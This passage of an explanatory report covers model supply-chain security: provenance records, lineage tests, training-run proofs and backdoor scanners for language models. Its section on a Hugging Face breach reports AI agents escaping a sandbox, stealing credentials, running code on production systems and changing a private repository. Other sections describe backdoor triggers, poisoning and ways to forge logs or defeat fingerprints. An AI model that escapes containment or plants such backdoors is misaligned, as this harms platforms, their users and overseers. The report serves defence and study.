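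The amount of missing information may be small, though. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories that disclosed more than usual. After they worked out one software build setting and, for some models, how the publisher had compressed each part, seven of the eight matched the published files bit for bit. If publishers recorded these details, users could check compressed models much as Wheeler's method checks compilers. But the check would cover only the compression step. If the original weights contained a backdoor, even an honest compression would reproduce it.

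### Model files that run code

Some model files can run malicious code when they are loaded, before the model produces any output. Python programmers have long saved models in a format called *pickle*, which stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Loading the file runs those instructions, which can include commands unrelated to the model.

Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* describes attackers uploading model files that contain hidden code to public hubs, sometimes with official-looking branding. When a developer loads one, the code may steal the passwords to the company's cloud account or install a program that gives the attacker remote control. The model usually works normally, so the developer doesn't notice. Unit 42 advises scanning model files and loading them in an isolated environment first.

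Hugging Face developed a safer format, *Safetensors*, which stores the weights as plain data with no instructions to run. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes it as guaranteeing that a file cannot run code remotely. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, only 6.6% of the models released with weights used it. That figure counts each model once, however often it is downloaded, so it doesn't show how often people load the riskier formats.

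Safetensors can't stop a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights themselves. It also doesn't protect against harmful code in other files in the same download. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face. A separate loading script in the download installed a program that stole information from Windows computers.

### What publishers write down

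The usual record of a model's origin is its *model card*, a page where the publisher describes the model and may name its parent. A *bill of materials* is a more formal, machine-readable list. In the GitHub discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean distinguishes three records: a bill of materials lists a model's components, including its training datasets, base model and software dependencies; a provenance attestation describes how the model was built; and a signature establishes who published the model and that its files are intact.

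The publisher normally fills in both the card and the bill of materials, and nobody else vouches for the entries. A publisher can sign a bill of materials, which proves who made the claims but not that they are true. If Alder fine-tuned another company's model and wrote that it had trained its own from scratch, the signature on that false entry would still be valid.

CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, proposes building these records in three stages. Publishers would start with basic signatures, then link each model's signature to those of the models and other components it came from. In the third stage, software could check a model's records against a company's rules. This would help the retailer trace a model through several honest developers. However, hashes of the parent and child models don't prove that one came from the other, so each link would still depend on someone telling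 the truth.

*modelDNA* points out that most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and descriptions of compressed models leave out most of the information needed to check them. A builder may have to work out a model's parent from the model itself.

### Testing for a common ancestor

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use the weights of two models to test whether they were trained independently. It works because training normally starts from random numbers.

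Each layer of a language model contains thousands of *hidden units*, each of which does a small calculation with its own weights. Their order is arbitrary, because the model computes exactly the same thing if someone shuffles the units and rearranges their connections to match. When two models start from separate random numbers, the seventh unit in one is no more likely to resemble the seventh unit in the other than to resemble any other unit there. Fine-tuning, however, adjusts the units but leaves them in their places.

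The test compares a layer of one model with the same layer of the other. It pairs each unit $i$ in the first with a similar unit $\pi(i)$ in the second, choosing the pairs so that the overall similarity is as high as possible. It then measures how well the two orders agree:

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}\big(\pi(i)-i\big)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

where $h$ is the number of units. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, then $\pi(i)=i$, the sum is zero and $r=1$. For unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, and $r$ is close to zero. The test converts $r$ into a *p-value*, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

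Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs. Their p-values were around $10^{-308}$ or lower, too small for the program to store, whereas unrelated pairs gave ordinary values such as 0.16 or 0.60. A tester can therefore set a very strict threshold and expect almost no false alarms, even without knowing anything about how the second model was trained.

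The result held even after heavy fine-tuning. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 and was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B. It correctly found no relation between two OLMo models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

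A positive result doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. A negative result doesn't rule out hidden behavior learned from another model. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights and learned only from the teacher's outputs. In *Phantom Transfer*, hidden sentiments passed between model families through text, and this test would find no relation between those models.

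Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In many models, however, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and any shuffle that preserves behaviour should have to move both sets together. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using the activity from each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

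This version also works on models of different designs. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B the developer had reused to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of 32 layer components with one they had trained from scratch. Unlike the first test, it has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but its results for 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like chance.

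Later methods look for other patterns in the weights. *SELF* (2025) reports identifying all six fine-tuned descendants of Llama 2 7B in its comparison, including some that an older method had missed. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that existing approaches can fail to tell models apart in many lineage cases, so the near-perfect results on the Llama family may not hold for every kind of descent.

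### Testing a model through its answers

Many companies sell access to a model without releasing its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for these models that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers.

The tester gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word. The similarity $\mu$ is the share of $T$ prompts on which the two models, $f$ and $g$, produce the same first token:

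$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big].$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Unrelated models also often agree, so the tester measures the suspect's similarity to other models too. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest other model on 45%. The gap of 15 percentage points is almost seven standard errors, far too large to be chance. The tester reports a link only if the possible parent is significantly more similar to the suspect than every other model is, after allowing for the number of comparisons.

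In trials on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test found 80–90% of the real links between models and their descendants, and 90–95% of the links it reported were real. In the larger of the two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others. If a company screened mostly unrelated models, a larger share of the links it found would be false. The models tested were also much smaller than most models behind commercial agents, with no more than 4 billion weights each.

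Some of the errors would remain however many prompts the tester used. Two medical models from different developers might give similar answers because they do similar work, and heavy fine-tuning can erase a model's resemblance to its parent. If one of the comparison models also descends from that parent without the tester knowing, the real parent won't stand out.

Newer tests use prompts chosen to bring out a model's peculiarities. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts that make a base model and its descendants favour particular tokens. It reports high detection rates and almost no false positives on about 700 suspect models. *Stemma* (2026) needs only written answers from the suspect model, but it needs token probabilities from the possible parent.

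Like *Stemma*, Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to fool the test. That is reasonable if a publisher merely forgot to name the parent, but not if the publisher is hiding it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) designed attacks against a range of these methods and defeated most of them almost every time, with little loss in the model's usefulness. One weakness was that some test prompts look unusual enough for a model's owner to recognise and filter.

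*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a more resistant method, which compares the paths that two models' internal computations take. In a test, an attacker who knew the whole procedure trained a descendant to look different from its parent, and this reduced the measured similarity only slightly. But the attacker didn't have the owner's 200 test inputs, so the protection may depend on keeping those secret.

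### How Composer's base model became known

The best-known recent case of an undisclosed parent model came to light without any of these tests. In March 2026, the American company Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, released its Composer 2 model. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

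Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, whereas Llemma's extra training was less than half as long as its parent's. Zhu and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether a lineage test would have worked on Composer. Customers could not have tested the weights anyway, because they used Composer through Cursor's software.

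The omission mattered to anyone choosing a model by its origin. Booz Allen tested Kimi K2.5 for insecure code, and a company that rejected Kimi after reading such a study could have kept using Composer without realising it was descended from Kimi. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base model.

### What protects users when a hub is breached

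On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had broken in during an internal test of its models' hacking abilities.

In its later technical report, OpenAI explains that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test and put the agents in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. On 8 July, the agents began exploiting an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied the sandbox with packages, and got out. They then searched Hugging Face for solutions to the test.

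The agents found users' login credentials that were already exposed online. They also uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's systems reveal secrets or run the agents' code when processing them. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, obtained more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They changed the code in one private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, but nobody merged or released it.

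Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. But the agents could have done some tampering. OpenAI reports that one agent found credentials for 14 users and confirmed that their accounts could write to the platform. An attacker trying to spread a backdoor could presumably have used such accounts to replace any models the accounts controlled.

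A signature would protect users from such a replacement if the publisher had made it with a key the hub didn't hold. The attacker could upload new weights but couldn't sign them as the publisher, so the check would fail for anyone who verified the signer. A hash shown on the hub offers much less protection, because an attacker who can change the file may be able to change the hash too. The builder would need a hash recorded before the breach or published somewhere else. Automatic signing at upload could also fail to protect users if it let anyone with a stolen password sign as the publisher.

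In OpenAI's own systems, the agents took a signing key from Artifactory and used it to forge an administrator's pass, which Artifactory accepted. Sigstore's short-lived keys reduce the danger from stolen keys, but someone who took over a publisher's login account could still sign as that publisher. The public log would give the real publisher a chance to notice.

The agents also got Artifactory inside OpenAI to store their own software package under the name of a trusted one, so any system requesting the trusted package could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any system had run it. Comparing the package's hash with one recorded earlier would have revealed the switch despite the matching name.

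The other measures would do little against replaced weights. Safetensors would stop the new file from running code when loaded, but the weights could still contain a backdoor. An attacker with control of the page could leave the model card as it was or rewrite it. A lineage test would correctly find that the doctored model was closely related to the original. A builder who first downloaded an unsigned model after the breach would have nothing to compare it with, unless someone else had kept an earlier copy or its hash.

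## Can anyone prove what a model was trained on?

A signature identifies who published a model, and a lineage test can show which model it descends from, but neither shows what data the model was trained on. To find that out, a builder can start with the records that come with a dataset. If the builder doesn't trust the trainer to have used that dataset, they also need evidence about the training itself.

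### What a dataset record can establish

A useful record lists where each part of a dataset came from, who collected it, how they processed it and what licence covers it. Many records fall short of this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, which found problems with licences and attribution across widely used collections.

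A hash gives firmer evidence, but only that the data hasn't changed. If the furniture retailer hashes its 4,000 traces on delivery, it can later tell whether anyone has altered them. One common method, a *Merkle tree*, hashes each trace separately, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash represents the whole dataset. The vendor can then prove that a particular trace belongs to the dataset by revealing that trace and about 12 hashes, without revealing the other traces.

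This works only if the dataset is a fixed set of files. In 2023, many large image collections were lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images was expensive or legally risky. Everyone who used such a list had to download the images again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the images could change after someone had checked them, because anyone who buys an expired domain name can put any picture at the old address.

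Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains behind ten such datasets. For $60, they could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of any one of the ten datasets, and 0.79% of the most exposed. Earlier poisoning attacks had often needed to control only 0.01% of the data. They knew of no real attack of this kind.

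The remedy is to publish a hash of every image along with its address, so that the downloading program can discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets now do this. However, harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so anyone who enforced the hashes would have lost two-thirds of the dataset.

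Hashes also don't help if an attacker poisons the data before it is first hashed. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues could predict roughly when the software would copy each page. An attacker could edit a page just before then. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer reversed it an hour later, and its hash would still be valid. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing else, such as a limit on rapid editing, stopped them. They recommended copying pages in a random order, or waiting long enough for editors to catch malicious edits.

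### Logging the training run

None of this shows that a trainer used the dataset. A contractor could publish the hash of the agreed traces and then train on different ones.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check the training itself. They wanted to let a model's owner prove that it had done the work, for example in a dispute with someone who had stolen the model. The trainer saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights, every $k$ steps. It also logs its settings, hashes of the data and which examples it used at each step. A verifier takes one checkpoint, repeats the next $k$ steps and compares the resulting weights $W'_{t+k}$ with the checkpoint $W_{t+k}$ that the trainer saved. The log passes if

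$$d(W'_{t+k},\,W_{t+k})<\delta$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The verifier has to allow some difference because the chips that do the training, graphics processors or GPUs, introduce small variations of their own. To save money, the verifier repeats only a few stretches, such as those where the weights moved furthest.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as training the model. Another group soon found a counterexample, described in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). A forger who has the final weights invents a series of checkpoints leading up to them in steps smaller than $\delta$, then adjusts the examples so that training on them hardly moves the weights. When a verifier repeats the training from one false checkpoint, the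 result is close enough to the next one to pass.

Fang and colleagues found that a stricter verifier could easily stop this attack, but they also devised forgeries that needed less computation and worked regardless of the verifier's settings. Checking only the largest movements was a weakness because it let a forger control which stretches the verifier examined. They concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training behaves.

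### Tying the run to its data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted this kind of log to test a trainer's claims about its data. Before training, the trainer hashes every example $d_1,\dots,d_a$ and combines the hashes with a number $r$ of its own choosing:

$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ r\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\circ$ means joining end to end. A public procedure turns the result $s$ into the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter of one example changes both completely. The trainer therefore can't choose convenient starting weights. It also can't easily design an example to push the weights in a particular direction, because it must fix the examples before it knows what the weights will be when training reaches each one.

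After training, the trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier recomputes $s$ and checks the starting weights and the order. It then tests whether each checkpoint remembers the data that the model had supposedly just seen. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the measure is

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen examples}-\text{loss on } d.$$

A high value means that the model predicts $d$ better than text it has never trained on. In experiments, $M$ was on average highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on $d$, and then fell. An invented checkpoint doesn't show this peak. Running these tests on 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, and the verifier can then rerun any stretch of training that looks suspicious.

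Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. They caught invented checkpoints and a log that joined two separate runs, which they detected because the model's memory of older data vanished at the join. They also found signs of a trainer skipping some of the data it claimed to have used.

Undeclared extra data is harder to catch, since the verifier can't test a model's memory of examples the verifier doesn't know about. When the trainer secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating the stretch exposed the false claim. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected, and that their method can't detect backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor may need only a few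 hundred documents. The method might show a regulator that a developer had hidden a whole category of data, but it offers little protection against poisoning.

It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model produces new examples as it trains and the trainer can't hash them in advance.

### Repeating a fine-tuning run exactly

A dishonest trainer can hide cheating within the tolerance for small differences. This tolerance is easier to remove in fine-tuning, where a run may take only a few hundred steps on one GPU, and the trainer can make the GPU produce identical results every time.

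*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an audit built on this basis. The contractor records every training step and seals the records with hashes so it can't rewrite them. The auditor chooses steps at random only after the records are sealed. For each one, the auditor repeats the training from the nearest earlier checkpoint up to that step and requires the result to match the record to the last bit.

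In one test, researchers trained an adapter for a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three violations. The auditor sampled ten steps and rejected the run when it reached a false report of how far the weights had moved. The audit took about 145 seconds, while the training took 363. Separate tests on models with up to 14 billion weights reproduced all 2,100 steps exactly. Making training reproducible slowed it by 13% to 50% for models of about 7 billion weights. The auditor also needed the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer.

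Whether a random check finds a cheat depends on how many steps the cheat altered. If $k$ of $N$ steps are bad and the auditor checks $s$, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

$$P=1-\binom{N-k}{s}\bigg/\binom{N}{s}.$$

Ten random checks in a run of 200 steps have a 5% chance of including a bad step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of including at least one if there are ten. Poisoning might take only a few bad steps. Xia and colleagues used 32 examples per step in their main experiments, so the 100 poisoned traces that gave Boisvert and colleagues a reliable backdoor would fit into four steps. Ten random checks would include at least one of those four about 19% of the time. Repeating the steps before each target raises the chance somewhat. But nobody seems to have tested whether poison works as well when it is packed into four steps as when it is spread out.

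Xia and colleagues also tried aiming the checks at steps with unusual records. Compared with purely random checks that had the same chance of hitting a bad step, this cut auditing time by 49% or 67% when the cheating involved changing the learning rate. It increased auditing time by 38% when the cheating involved skipping updates, because those steps looked normal. Neither test involved secretly added traces.

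A retailer whose training run takes only six minutes, however, has little reason to check just a sample, because it can pay a second firm to repeat the whole run. *Verde* (2025) describes how to resolve a dispute if the two results differ. A referee finds the first training step at which they diverge, then the single operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. This exposes a false result as long as at least one of the firms is honest. The process costs at least twice as much as training once, and the arithmetic that makes different types of hardware produce the same results added about 60% for a model with 1 billion weights.

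### Cryptographic proofs

In all of these methods, someone outside the trainer's company sees the data and the weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* can avoid this. The trainer publishes a *commitment* to the data and weights, a short fingerprint that prevents the trainer from changing them later. The trainer then writes each training step as a huge set of equations and produces a proof that it knows numbers satisfying them all. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the numbers.

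The check is fast because the verifier doesn't redo the arithmetic. For a sum with $2^n$ terms, one widely used protocol takes only $n$ rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer must give an answer consistent with its earlier ones. A trainer who started with a false total will almost certainly contradict itself before the end.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proving the full training of a language model "prohibitively expensive". The largest model in its table of earlier training proofs is an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, and proving a single training step for it took 882 seconds.

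Adapters make the problem smaller because most of the weights stay fixed. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved steps of adapter training for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights. Each step used one example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. Checking took less than four seconds. A survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), reports that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the retailer trained on each of its 4,000 traces once this way, and every step needed new commitments, the proof would take one GPU roughly two to five weeks.

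Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step for a proof that also covers the dataset's sources, its licences and limits on how much each source may contribute. The survey lists the size of their model as not reported, so these times are hard to compare with the others.

Some researchers save time by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to link a model to an approved dataset without proving every training step. Liang and colleagues prove only a finished model's score on a test. Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds. The trainer must commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, so the trainer can't tailor the model to the questions. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, and a backdoored model could still earn a good score.

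Even a complete proof of adapter training takes the base weights as given, so it will still be valid if they already contain a backdoor.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, which the rest of the computer can't read or alter. When a program starts inside one, the hardware signs a measurement of the software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how to extend this signing to training. One key signs a record of the software that loads first, and another signs the code and data that load afterwards. An auditor with the full logs can compare them with the signatures.

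Enclaves are far faster than cryptographic proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for running a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. These figures are for running a finished model. Training may have a higher overhead, particularly across many GPUs that have to encrypt their traffic with each other. For older GPUs, which have no enclave, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes having a small trusted program on the main processor repeat a random sample of the GPU's work.

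The weak point is the hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the chain of signatures ends at the manufacturer. In 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, which matters if the contractor under suspicion owns the machine.

| Method | Largest model tested | Added cost | Whom or what the builder must trust |
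|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tests and partial repeats (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus any repeats | A verifier who sees everything, and tests that nobody has proved secure |
| Exact repeats of sampled steps (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion, adapter only | Training 13–50% slower at about 7 billion, plus the audit | The auditor, and luck in the choice of steps |
| Duplicate training (*Verde*) | 1 billion | At least double, plus about 60% | At least one honest trainer, and the referee |
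| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion, adapter only | About 1,000 times the training step | The cryptography, and the equations describing the training |
| Secure hardware (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | 70 billion, running only | Under 7% at 8 billion, running only | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access |

Repeating the run looks like the best choice for the retailer. It already owns the traces and will receive the finished adapter, so it gains little from the secrecy that makes zero-knowledge proofs take so much computation. The developer of the base model, by contrast, usually wants to keep its data private, and its training run is far too large for a customer to repeat.

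### Models that publish everything

Some developers publish a model's weights, data and training recipe together, as with OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, so they don't need a proof that keeps the data secret. But retraining gives slightly different weights even with the same data and recipe, so an outsider can't tell whether the original run included a few extra documents.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different GPUs add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies build up over a training run.

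In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this obstacle for a model with 1.6 billion weights. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every supported machine and standardizes other details that differ between chips. It also keeps the training data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs. They published the full pretraining dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a tool that repeats any single step. The tool runs on ordinary processors and Apple computers as well as Nvidia GPUs, and its result should match the published run exactly.

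One ordinary machine couldn't repeat the entire training run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Together, the volunteers need to check every step, because a trainer could put poisoned documents in any step that nobody checked.

Outsiders have partially checked open models. Choi and colleagues tested Pythia using its published data order and found the expected peaks in memorization in the parts they sampled. This supports the developers' account of those parts but couldn't rule out a small addition to the training data. No one seems to have published a complete outside audit of an open language model yet. *OPEN-1B* makes one possible, though for a much smaller model than most builders would choose for an agent.

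### Poison in honestly declared data

Suppose the retailer's contractor hashes the vendor's 4,000 traces, trains on exactly those, and supplies a valid proof that it did. If 100 of the traces were poisoned, the agent would learn the backdoor and the proof would still be valid. Xia and colleagues say explicitly that their audit is not meant to catch harmful data that the trainer has honestly declared.

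The proof would still help an investigator, who could rule out that the contractor switched the data and concentrate on the traces and the base model. If someone later found poison in the vendor's collection, the hashes would also identify the other models trained on it. But someone would have to find the poison first, and the screening models that Boisvert and colleagues tested missed nearly all of the directly poisoned traces. With subliminal learning, there may be nothing in the traces to find. A dataset record should therefore name the model that produced the traces, so that a builder can investigate that model as well as its output.

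## How well do scanners find backdoors?

A model can be signed and have an honest training record but still contain a backdoor it learned from poisoned data. A buyer who has the weights can also examine the model with a *scanner*, a program that estimates whether a model contains a backdoor. Some scanners suggest what the trigger might be, which is more useful than a score alone because the buyer can test it.

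### What TrojAI learned

IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded a large research programme on scanners called TrojAI. It began in 2020, and its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026). NIST, the US standards institute, trained collections of clean and backdoored models and gave some of them to competing research teams. Each team used these examples to develop a scanner, which NIST then tested on models the team had never seen. The teams settled on two main approaches.

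*Weight analysis* looks for unusual patterns in the numbers themselves, without running the model. One TrojAI method writes out a model's weights as a single long list $T$, subtracts the weights of a reference model, and keeps the 1,000 most informative positions. It then computes

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot T+b)}},$$

which estimates the probability that the model has a backdoor. The researchers fitted $w$ and $b$ to models that they already knew to be clean or backdoored.

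The measure of success was *AUC*, the chance that the scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner gets 1. This method reached 0.99 on a set of image recognition models and 0.97 on models that answer questions. But on two sets of models that detect objects in pictures, it reached 0.96 and 0.52.

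Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models and much worse on large, complex ones. In a larger model, traces of a backdoor are harder to distinguish from ordinary variation, and an attacker has more places to put it. The scanner may also need more example models to learn from, and each costs more to train. Quantising a model can shift its weights in ways that hide a backdoor or look like one.

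In *trigger inversion*, the scanner searches for an input that makes the model do the same strange thing on many different examples. For an image classifier, it might adjust a small patch until the model labels any picture containing the patch "stop sign". This takes far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models in the competition grew.

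Backdoor triggers are harder to search for in text than in pictures. A program can change a colour by a tiny amount and test whether that helps, but there is nothing halfway between two words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-token phrases. Whoever runs the scan may also not know what bad output to look for.

Scanners also flagged models that nobody had tampered with, and these false alarms persisted throughout the programme. If a model's training pictures always show cows on grass, it may learn to identify cows by the grass, and a patch of grass then works as a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these accidental shortcuts "natural trojans". A buyer might still want to know about these shortcuts, since an attacker who discovers one can use it. As with the insecure code from Chinese models, finding the behaviour doesn't show whether anyone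 intended it.

They call language models a "security crisis", because there are too many possible inputs to search and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, which fits the mixed results of the removal methods described earlier.

Four teams' scanners had perfect AUC scores in a TrojAI round on language models, but NIST had admitted a backdoored model to that round only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. When testers later ran the same four scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference. But an unreliable backdoor can be good enough for an attacker, because a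 fraudster whose trigger gets a false refund from the furniture retailer one time in three can write again after a failed attempt.

### Making a model recite its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to search far fewer phrases. Their four-step scanner gets the model to write out parts of its own training data and looks for the trigger there.

The first step relies on language models memorising some of their training text. The backdoored models in this study recited poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a message itself, often very like one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how varied the output should be. Depending on the model family and task, the trigger appeared in an average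 of 42% to 95% of these outputs.

In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters and keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping fragments and takes those from the largest group as its candidates.

The third step ranks short pieces of these fragments by how much they disturb the model. The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes

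$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma\,A(x,p)+\delta\,H(x,p)+\zeta\,D(x,p)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weightings, and a low total is suspicious. Each term measures a different sign of a trigger:

- $A$ is the average *attention* from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. Attention determines how much the processing of one token draws on another. Backdoored models processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this number was low.
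- $H$ is the average *entropy* of the model's predictions, which for probabilities $q_v$ is $-\sum_v q_v\log q_v$. It is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when the model is almost certain. A trigger that always produces the same sentence makes it fall sharply.
- $D$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then averages the log-probabilities of those same tokens with the candidate present. A real trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely.

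In the last step, the scanner takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them really changes what the model does.

Most of the tests used a backdoor that makes a model repeat one hostile sentence. The scanner found it in 36 of 41 models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and two were other people's uploads to Hugging Face. In each of the five misses, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step ranked it too low.

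The scanner did not always have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. This makes the search easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

A second backdoor made models write insecure code. Because the triggered output varies with the prompt, entropy falls less and the attention pattern is fainter. The scanner caught five of six models, although the triggers it recovered were generally less exact. One candidate looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

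Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. That is true of the first two steps, but they gave entropy the most weight when looking for the repeated sentence and attention the most weight when looking for insecure code. They also used a different final test for each, measuring how similar the model's answers to unrelated questions became for the sentence and counting vulnerabilities for the code. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run several versions of the test and hope that one suited the backdoor.

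Even so, this scanner did better than two recent rivals that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran on the same models. Both rivals found fewer backdoors than their papers had reported. One detected none of the backdoors unless the researchers gave it the exact hidden behaviour.

### A larger and more varied test

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built a much bigger collection of about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some of the backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests or label them as safe. Others make the model's tone negative, in general or about one famous person. The triggers include single words, longer phrases, a style of writing and mentions of a person.

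The defender in *ToxScreen* has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Hughes and colleagues first tried automated searches that adjust a short string of tokens step by step to bring out the bad behaviour. The searches never recovered a planted trigger, but instead found *jailbreaks*, strings that get around a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

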